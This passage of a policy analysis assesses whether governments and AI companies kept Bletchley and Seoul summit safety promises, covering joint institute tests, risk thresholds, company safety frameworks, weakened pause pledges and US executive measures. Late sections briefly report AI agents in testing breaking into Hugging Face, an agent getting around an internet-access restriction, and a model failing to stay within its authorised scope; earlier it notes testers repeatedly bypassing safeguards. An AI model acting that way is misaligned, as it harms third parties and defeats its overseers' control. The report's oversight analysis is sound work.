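Both companies received the findings before release. Anthropic released its model even though both institutes had repeatedly got past the safeguards they tested. Rival models already on the market had the same weakness, so the decision was not obviously reckless, but it shows that a poor result was not enough by itself to stop a release. The institutes did not report whether either company changed its model in response. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the model, mentions the institutes' tests but says they are "not included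 in this report", so the first users of o1 could not read the findings.

When the Network met in San Francisco in November 2024, Raimondo said, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people" (TIME), though the tests could not show which models would. At the same event, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported making tests of advanced models mandatory but said governments would have to be careful about how they did it.

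The institutes had a good reason not to declare models safe or unsafe. Their methods were new, they had little time, and a pass or fail would have implied more confidence than the evidence allowed. Even so, the tests did not restrict the release of models, and the Bletchley statement had not promised that they would.

### What happened to the thresholds

The proposals described in paragraph W3 were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes addressed thresholds in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, issued on 20 November 2024, less than three months before that summit.

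In it, the ten members agree that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Under "actionable", they suggest comparing a model's estimated risk with "tolerance levels or thresholds", and add that risk tolerance "can be defined in advance". They do not define any level at which a model would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The Network is "committed to building on" the six qualities, but members can carry out and adapt risk assessments as they choose.

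The Centre for Future Generations, an outside group, made a more specific proposal in *AI risk thresholds*. It urged the governments going to Paris to adopt interim thresholds based on whether a model could help with biological synthesis, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code, along with a limit on the computing power used in training. Experts would then replace the descriptions of these abilities with measurable levels where they could.

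CFG's first recommendation was that governments agree on the need for international thresholds, which suggests that they had not yet published a joint proposal. This evidence is only indirect, because governments could have submitted a proposal later or worked through another body, such as the OECD. The institutes had set no common threshold by November 2024, and it remains unproven that the Seoul governments put a joint proposal to the Paris summit.

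The joint tests show why a numerical threshold would have been difficult to apply. In the first exercise, the UK institute reported that the upgraded Claude solved 36 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks. It reported 46 percent for the same model when it used it as a comparison for o1, on a set of tasks of the same size and make-up. Changes in the testing software or scoring may explain the gap. With a threshold of 40 percent, the model would have been below it in the first exercise and above it in the second.

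CFG replied to such problems that regulators in fields such as radiology and food safety set interim limits by expert judgement when data are scarce. It argued that imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty. This is persuasive for W3, because the ministers had aimed only to produce proposals for consideration. Governments had reason to propose cautious or descriptive thresholds because measurements were unreliable, and they could have done so by February 2025.

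### The Network and its first joint test

The United States turned the Seoul leaders' "shared ambition" for a network of institutes into an organisation within six months. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent but were not founding members, and TIME noted China's absence.

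Before the meeting, CSIS urged the members to agree on priorities, deliverables and timelines, which the Seoul text lacked. The members met part of this request in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which describes the network as a forum for technical expertise and lists four priorities: research, good practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. The members wrote that they "intend" to pursue these priorities, and left the details of governance and the meeting schedule for discussion in San Francisco.

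The Network had also completed a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already released to the public, before it met. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test. According to NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024), it covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes claims that a supplied text does not support. Korea AISI lists the three sets of questions as GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (a broad exam in many languages).

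The testing exercise did not measure a catastrophic risk, and the Network did not claim that it did. In *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, its members called the exercise a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders. Their main finding was that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could change the results. This finding was useful to governments that might later rely on one another's tests of more dangerous abilities.

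The exercise also appears to have fulfilled the US–UK memorandum's plan for a joint test on a publicly accessible model. The tests of Claude and o1 went further in that they took place before release, but they fit that description less well. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants in the second Network exercise, held in February 2025.

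### The $11 million and the national security taskforce

At the launch, NIST announced more than $11 million in research funding from governments and private funders, all of it for work on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video generated by AI). The harms it listed were child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, fraud and impersonation, which are serious but not catastrophic risks.

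| Pledger | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for the fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Research on synthetic content |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting synthetic content and reducing its risks |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
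| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million | Safeguards against security and public safety risks from model outputs |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | Research on synthetic content |

The pledges total about $11.3 million, counting only one year of South Korea's, with roughly $7 million coming from governments. The American contribution was the largest for the year, but USAID could spend it on much more than synthetic content, so the headline overstated the money for that research. The AI Safety Fund's contribution was the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because safeguards on a model's outputs could also stop the model from helping with a weapon.

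On the same occasion the United States announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which dealt with those dangers directly. It brought together experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*), and the US institute chaired it. Its subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Ten national laboratories had joined by late December, according to PNNL (2024), which was one of them.

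The taskforce was better suited than the Network to testing for catastrophic risk. Some of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon is secret, and a government is unlikely to share it with nine partners. Experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security also helped with the test of o1, although NIST did not attribute that work to TRAINS.

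But TRAINS was meant to implement Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, according to Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*. It did not carry out an international promise. NIST said TRAINS aimed to maintain American leadership in AI and prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation. The money announced for the Network at the San Francisco launch went mainly to addressing fake and abusive content, while the most direct work on weapons of mass harm stayed inside the US government.

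### The scientific report

Britain, through UK AISI, did most to organise the scientific report promised at Bletchley. How much the United States contributed is unclear, but the promise to nominate experts required very little of any country except the host.

### Which promises governments kept

The table shows how far governments had kept each promise, as worded, by January 2025. "Partly" means they did some of what they had described but left a significant gap.

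| Promise or plan | What governments did | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Raimondo at Bletchley: a formal partnership between the US and UK institutes | Signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 | Yes |
| US–UK memorandum: at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | Tested Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore | Yes, on a natural reading |
| Bletchley: a role in seeing that outside evaluations take place | Arranged access with two US developers and published one joint test for each | Partly |
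| Bletchley: a plan to share test results with countries where a model is in use | Exchanged results between the two institutes and published summaries, but without the UK's findings on biology | Partly |
| Seoul: an ambition to develop a network of institutes | Launched it with ten members | Yes |
| US plan of May 2024: a meeting of institutes in the San Francisco area that year | Held it in November | Yes |
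| Seoul, paragraph W3: an ambition to have threshold proposals ready before Paris | Agreed on general qualities of risk assessment, with no common threshold | Unproven |
| Bletchley: an international scientific report | Published an interim version by May 2024, with Britain coordinating | Yes, so far as it was due |

Governments used the verb "plan" both at Bletchley, for investing in tests, and at Seoul, for identifying thresholds, but they made more progress on testing. Within about a year of the Bletchley promise, American and British testers had published detailed findings on a new frontier model. On thresholds, the institutes had produced a list of desirable qualities. Part of the reason is probably that two institutes could test a model as soon as one willing company gave them access, whereas a shared threshold needed agreement among 27 governments and the European Union. A shared threshold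 would also have put pressure on developers to act when a model reached it.

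## Whether companies kept the promises they made at Seoul

At Seoul, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk, and to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below them. The next day, ministers only planned to identify such thresholds, and no government made as firm a commitment on catastrophic risk in the summit texts. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published a safety framework, and six of those frameworks had conditions for stopping both development and deployment. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause, though OpenAI later stopped some training and shelved a release.

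### What the companies promised

The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Nine of the 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the French summit of February 2025. The framework had to cover four steps:

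1. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explains how it chose them and monitors how close its models are to them.
3. It describes the mitigations that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.
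4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that level. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

OpenAI's framework, for example, as quoted in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sets a "High" threshold for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the "Critical" threshold, which requires safeguards during development too.

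The Seoul promises do well on most of the five questions. They name the actors, use "will" and "commit", and set a result and a date. They are weaker on subject matter, because the companies' text refers to "severe risks" without mentioning weapons or loss of control. They are weakest on checking, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons.

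Britain and South Korea "secured" these promises, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The United States only "noted" them in the Seoul Declaration. The promises did leave room for US involvement, because companies were to take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate" and share with them details too sensitive to publish. But the promises did not require any government to give that advice or read what companies sent.

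### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration had a stronger claim to an earlier set of promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies agreed to do:

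- test models by attacking them, with both staff and outsiders taking part
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on models' abilities and limits
- research risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

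The Seoul text repeats all eight White House commitments in the same order as "current best practices", and xAI was the only American company at Seoul that had not already accepted them. The White House version was more specific about the dangers, since its testing commitment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyber capabilities. But none of the eight committed a company to defining an intolerable level of risk or to stopping when it reached one. Companies first accepted those duties as a group at Seoul, in a text that the US government did not announce.

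### How many companies published a framework

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the number of signatories to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 frameworks published by about that time. The list is undated, but it includes the new signatories and omits the framework that Nvidia had published by March. Ten of the 11 frameworks came from the original 16 signatories, and xAI's was only a draft.

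Seven signatories had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia's framework brought the total to 12 in March 2025, and METR still counted 12 that December. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, found that Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework in mid-2026. Nine of the 11 American signatories, all except IBM and Inflection, published a framework, a higher share than among the other signatories.

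The Seoul summit probably prompted several of these frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while its March edition covered 12 companies. A shared deadline is the most plausible reason for such a quick increase. But the summit did not prompt two of the most detailed frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023.

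### What the frameworks contain

METR read each framework and recorded which elements it included. The table shows the elements closest to the Seoul promises. The row for both halting conditions comes from comparing METR's lists of companies.

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 (of 12) | Frameworks with it, December 2025 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 |
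| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Both halting conditions | 6 | 6 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |

Six companies had conditions for both development and deployment. They were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By December, Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. The Seoul clause covers both development and deployment, so fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the whole clause into a published framework.

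METR's count does not measure how firm each clause is. It includes both Meta and xAI as having thresholds, but Meta's framework said that the company "will stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk, while xAI described thresholds that it "may utilize".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause.

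Low scores against nuclear power's standard are unsurprising, because that industry has had decades to develop its methods. Comparing AI companies with each other is fairer. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so immature science only partly explains the vague wording.

In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) compared the original 16 companies' policies directly with the Seoul promises. It found that most companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component, though it credited Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity and deceptive models. The standard is strict enough that Meta, which had a detailed framework, failed it along with Mistral, which had none. The grades also depend on one group's judgement, mainly of the policies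 as written.

### Whether companies followed what they published

A company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions without describing them. Soon after the Seoul summit, the forum post *new voluntary commitments ai seoul summit* welcomed the promises but criticized people for paying almost no attention to whether companies followed such frameworks.

Wang and colleagues examined what companies did, but they studied the White House commitments rather than the Seoul ones and relied only on companies' own disclosures. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on about 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83, Anthropic at 80 and Apple at 13.

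The average says little about catastrophic risk, because it also covers privacy, education and watermarking. Many companies even earned full marks on watermarking because they made no audio or image models. The results on dangerous capabilities were worse:

- Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every danger the White House had listed.
- Only the same two showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
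- Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which matters because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17 percent for weight security, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure fits what the paper reports about how many companies scored zero and how high the others scored.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since companies have good reasons not to disclose some security measures. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed the company's behavior, because the company may have been doing the same work before it promised anything.

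Evidence on the Seoul promises themselves depends even more on companies' own reports. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had substantially implemented their frameworks. The institute could not verify companies' claims, and its reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Testing this late falls short of the aim of assessing risks early, because a model that evades control could do harm before its public release.

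### The weaker pledges of 2026

Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions from 3.0 to 3.4. Version 3.0 dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

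The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long favoured aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Their grades are therefore opinions from one side of the debate, but the changes they describe are in the companies' own policies.

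There is a serious argument for making a pause conditional on rivals pausing too. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But every developer can reason the same way, and if each will stop only when its rivals do, none has to stop first, however dangerous its own model is.

Whether these changes broke the Seoul promise depends on how one reads the text. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model above their thresholds, with no exception for competition, so a policy that allows a company to continue because a rival has done so contradicts the plain meaning of that clause. But the same text allows companies to change their approaches if they explain why, and a company could argue that this covers the clause on stopping. On that reading, a company that publishes a weaker policy and explains why still complies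 with the commitments, but they lose most of their force.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release

OpenAI's threshold restricted its work on an unreleased model, Astra, in August 2026. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, so it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It began releasing Astra in September with a public version that refused advanced cyber requests. The Seoul text permits such a release if the safeguards are good enough.

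Other pauses followed incidents. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

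The shelved release is the closest known case to what the Seoul clause describes, because OpenAI held back a finished model that it could not control well enough. But it is weak evidence that the promise worked. A public hacking incident had just given OpenAI strong reasons of its own to be careful, and OpenAI alone decides when to resume. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), six months after it had dropped its pledge. Companies' written statements about pausing have been a poor guide to whether they pause.

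### What state laws made enforceable

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, turned part of the Seoul promise into law. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as quoted by METR. A company that ignores its published framework can face a penalty. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but add that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

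The Future of Life Institute also describes state requirements for reporting and audits. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq (April 2026). Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits, which would address the largest gap in the Seoul text, the lack of any outside check. The Illinois and California measures also protect employees who report catastrophic dangers.

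These laws make it harder for companies to hide or ignore their frameworks. The California law requires a company to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, but it lets the company make the most important choice, the level of risk at which it must stop. If a framework allows the company to continue whenever a rival does, the company can continue without violating the framework. The law may even encourage looser wording, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause.

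### How much credit governments deserve

The Biden administration deserves some credit for what American companies did. It obtained the White House commitments, and the UK government acknowledged that the Seoul promises built on them. The administration also created the testing institute that gave Anthropic and OpenAI a way to share models with the government. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time that the Seoul promises helped lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". California's law supports his claim, so persuading companies to publish standards can be useful even when no government is ready to impose them.

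But the administration can get credit for persuading the companies without having made the commitment itself. When Ukraine promised to give up its uranium in 2010, its own government had to keep the promise. When Anthropic changed its policy in 2026, the United States broke no promise, because it had never promised to make the company pause or to respond if it did not. For the same reason, a new president had nothing to withdraw from. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' promises to the White House stayed in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The companies themselves later loosened their pledges to pause.

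## The US law and money behind the diplomatic promises

The Biden administration gave its domestic AI policy more legal force than its international agreements. Two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden ordered officials to require safety reports from developers of the largest models. In his last week in office, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. Neither measure carried out a promise to another government, so the Trump administration could drop both without breaking any such promise.

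### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The order covers many subjects, including jobs, privacy and civil rights. Section 4.2, which deals directly with frontier AI, required the commerce secretary to demand reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. It cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, as the authority for this requirement.

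The order defined these models as large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were models that made it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enabled powerful cyberattacks, or that could evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because testers later got past such safeguards easily.

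Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run on whether its model could help non-state groups with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself. This list was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

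The rule also does well on the five questions. It named catastrophic risks, specified who had to report, used "shall require" and gave the commerce secretary 90 days to act. But it only required companies to report. Before NIST's guidance, a company that had run no relevant tests had no results to report. Nothing in section 4.2 allowed the government to hold back a model with alarming results.

The order's legal basis was open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that parts of it went beyond the Defense Production Act, which earlier presidents had used for crises in the supply and production of physical goods. The administration's best answer was that a government cannot protect the country from dangerous models it doesn't know about. That is a good reason to have the reports, but it doesn't settle whether Congress had authorised them in a law written for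 another purpose.

### Which models crossed the trigger

The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Until the commerce secretary set other conditions, the reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

The general trigger was high enough that Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that the Network later tested, reached only about 38 percent of it. Meta reported that the model had 405 billion parameters (learned numbers) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

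Other companies published less. Rough outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of the trigger and Google's Gemini Ultra at about half. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish totals for the models that the American and British institutes tested. Still, probably no general-purpose model released in 2023 or 2024 exceeded the trigger. The first widely estimated to have done so, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. At least one model did exceed the lower trigger for biological models. The biotechnology company EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10²⁴ operations to train its protein model ESM3, ten times that trigger.

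The rule covered planned training as well as finished models, so a company preparing a run above 10²⁶ operations had to report it before the model existed. The rule also covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that size running at full speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold for models in about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's maximum, so a month is more realistic.

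The order let the government demand reports from AI developers, but little is known about what officials learned from them or did with them. No company's report appears to have become public. The Commerce Department surveyed developers in 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but it did not finalize the rule before Biden left office.

### The national security memorandum

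Biden's order also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, according to the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He issued the memorandum on 24 October 2024, and it gave the US AI Safety Institute its clearest instructions on catastrophic risk.

Within 180 days, the institute was to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, according to RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024). According to the law firm Fenwick, the dangers the institute had to test for included help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the ability to automate the development of other models with such capabilities. The last two are close to the loss-of-control risks that the joint tests of Claude and o1 barely covered.

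The memorandum divided the more sensitive work among agencies. Lawfare reports that the National Security Agency was to concentrate on cyber threats, the Department of Energy on nuclear and radiological risks, and the Department of Homeland Security on chemical and biological ones. The Department of Energy also had to report to the president each year on nuclear and radiological risks, according to the American Institute of Physics. RAND reports that the agencies had 210 days to draw up a plan for classified tests concerning chemical and biological risks. The plan had to include ways to ensure that nobody mistook the tests for work on offensive weapons.

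The institute could test a model only if its developer cooperated. The instruction to test applied "subject to private sector cooperation", so the institute would have complied just by asking, even if every developer had refused. Developers could also ignore the institute's recommendations about a dangerous model. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to pass on the findings and "any associated recommendations", according to the memorandum as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

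The timing also weakened the memorandum, because it left most of this work to officials whom Biden's successor would choose. The 180 days ended on 22 April 2025, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*, three months after Biden left office. The classified testing plan was due a month after that. The institute had already started testing, however. It had tested Claude before Biden signed the memorandum, and it tested o1 soon afterwards.

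### The institute's money and legal footing

The United States gave its institute far less money than Britain gave its own. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, while the British government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK institute. The British money was start-up funding and the American figure covered only one year, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. The UK institute also had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, when the US institute had only recently filled its senior posts.

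The US institute achieved more than might be expected from its budget because it could borrow experts from the rest of the government, as it did for the test of o1, and was close to the most important companies. But it needed those companies' consent and other agencies' staff, whom a new administration could withdraw.

Congress had not established the institute by law, so a later commerce secretary could change its name and mission without asking Congress, as happened in 2025. The institute was still enough to satisfy the Bletchley clause on investing in testing, despite its small budget.

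### The AI Diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion rule, the strongest legal measure, came last and was unrelated to the summits. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025, requiring licences to export advanced AI chips or the weights of the most advanced models. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the rule's history. The department issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which suited export licences much better than the Defense Production Act suited safety reports. Breaches of export rules can bring civil or criminal penalties.

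The control on model weights bears most directly on catastrophic risk, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A licence requirement would have let the government block a transfer of weights, which neither the order nor the memorandum allowed it to do.

But the control had a limited scope. It used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, covered only certain closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. It would not have applied to a model whose developer published the weights for anyone to download. It also would not have stopped an ordinary product launch, because people abroad can use a chatbot without receiving its weights.

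The rule restricted other countries' access to technology and affected companies around the world. The United States wrote it alone, and no other government had agreed to it. According to Mondaq, it drew considerable pushback from American allies and the AI industry.

### What the law required and what other states had been promised

The table sets American domestic measures beside the closest wording in the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

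| Subject | What US law or presidential directive required | Closest summit wording |
|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | Companies above the trigger had to report them to the government | Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place |
| Government testing | The institute had to seek tests of at least two models within 180 days | Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing |
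| Model weights | Companies had to report how they protected them and, under the Diffusion rule, needed a licence to export some of them | No specific clause for governments; companies promised to protect unreleased weights |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report their location and total power | No specific clause |

The domestic wording was firmer on every subject. Biden's negotiators already had a precise rule on safety reports when they arrived at Bletchley, so the summit texts cannot have been vague because the negotiators had nothing definite to propose. Other governments might have refused a similar rule, and many had no frontier developers to apply it to.

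But the order suggests that the administration did not intend to export its mandatory reporting rule for companies. In Section 11, Biden told the secretary of state to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" for AI risks by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made, and by developing common principles for regulation and accountability.

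### How the measures ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress. The reporting rule immediately lost its basis. In June 2026 he signed an order on advanced AI that includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order encourages developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before their public release, Defense One (2026) reports, and forbids agencies to require licences or advance approval. Biden's order had required companies to provide information but not access to their models, while Trump's requires neither.

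The national security memorandum lasted longer, remaining formally in force until June 2026. That was well past its main testing deadlines, although it doesn't show whether officials did the testing. Trump then replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the old memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

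The new directive is mainly about getting military and intelligence agencies to use AI quickly. It still requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable, and calls for standard testing methods and joint red-team exercises with willing companies. Its public text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or the Commerce Department's testing institute. The directive also calls for a classified annex, which may address some of these subjects.

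The Diffusion rule took the longest to end. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the department should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce it. Commerce rescinded it through a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

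The replacement removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, but tightened some controls on chips. For example, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres in any country that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Trump administration was evidently willing to impose binding international controls on AI hardware, but it dropped the control on the models themselves before anyone had to comply with it.

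### Whether another government could object

No foreign government could legally enforce any of this. The order stated that it created no right that "any party" could enforce against the United States, and no international text required the United States to keep the order, the memorandum or the Diffusion rule. Signing the Council of Europe treaty did not change that, because repealing one domestic reporting rule would hardly defeat the treaty's purpose.

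A political objection is more plausible. Harris described the order in London on the summit's opening day and said she intended American policies to serve as a model for the world. Allies could reasonably have seen the order as the substance behind the mildly worded summit texts, and felt misled when Trump revoked it 15 months later. But Harris was describing a domestic policy and did not promise to keep it. Britain had somewhat better grounds to expect continuity, because it had signed a memorandum with the US institute. That memorandum expressed only intentions, however, and the revocation did not cancel it.

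Other governments had even less reason to complain when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, because those that had opposed its restrictions got what they wanted.

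## What changed after January 2025 and whether it was a reversal

In the first year after Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, his administration argued openly against international AI governance and refused to support several texts that Biden's officials would probably have backed, but it kept the government's programme for testing frontier models. In 2026, after a new model proved unusually good at hacking, the administration extended that testing, agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, and persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. Very few of its steps broke a promise that Biden had made to another government.

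### The Paris speech and the unsigned statement

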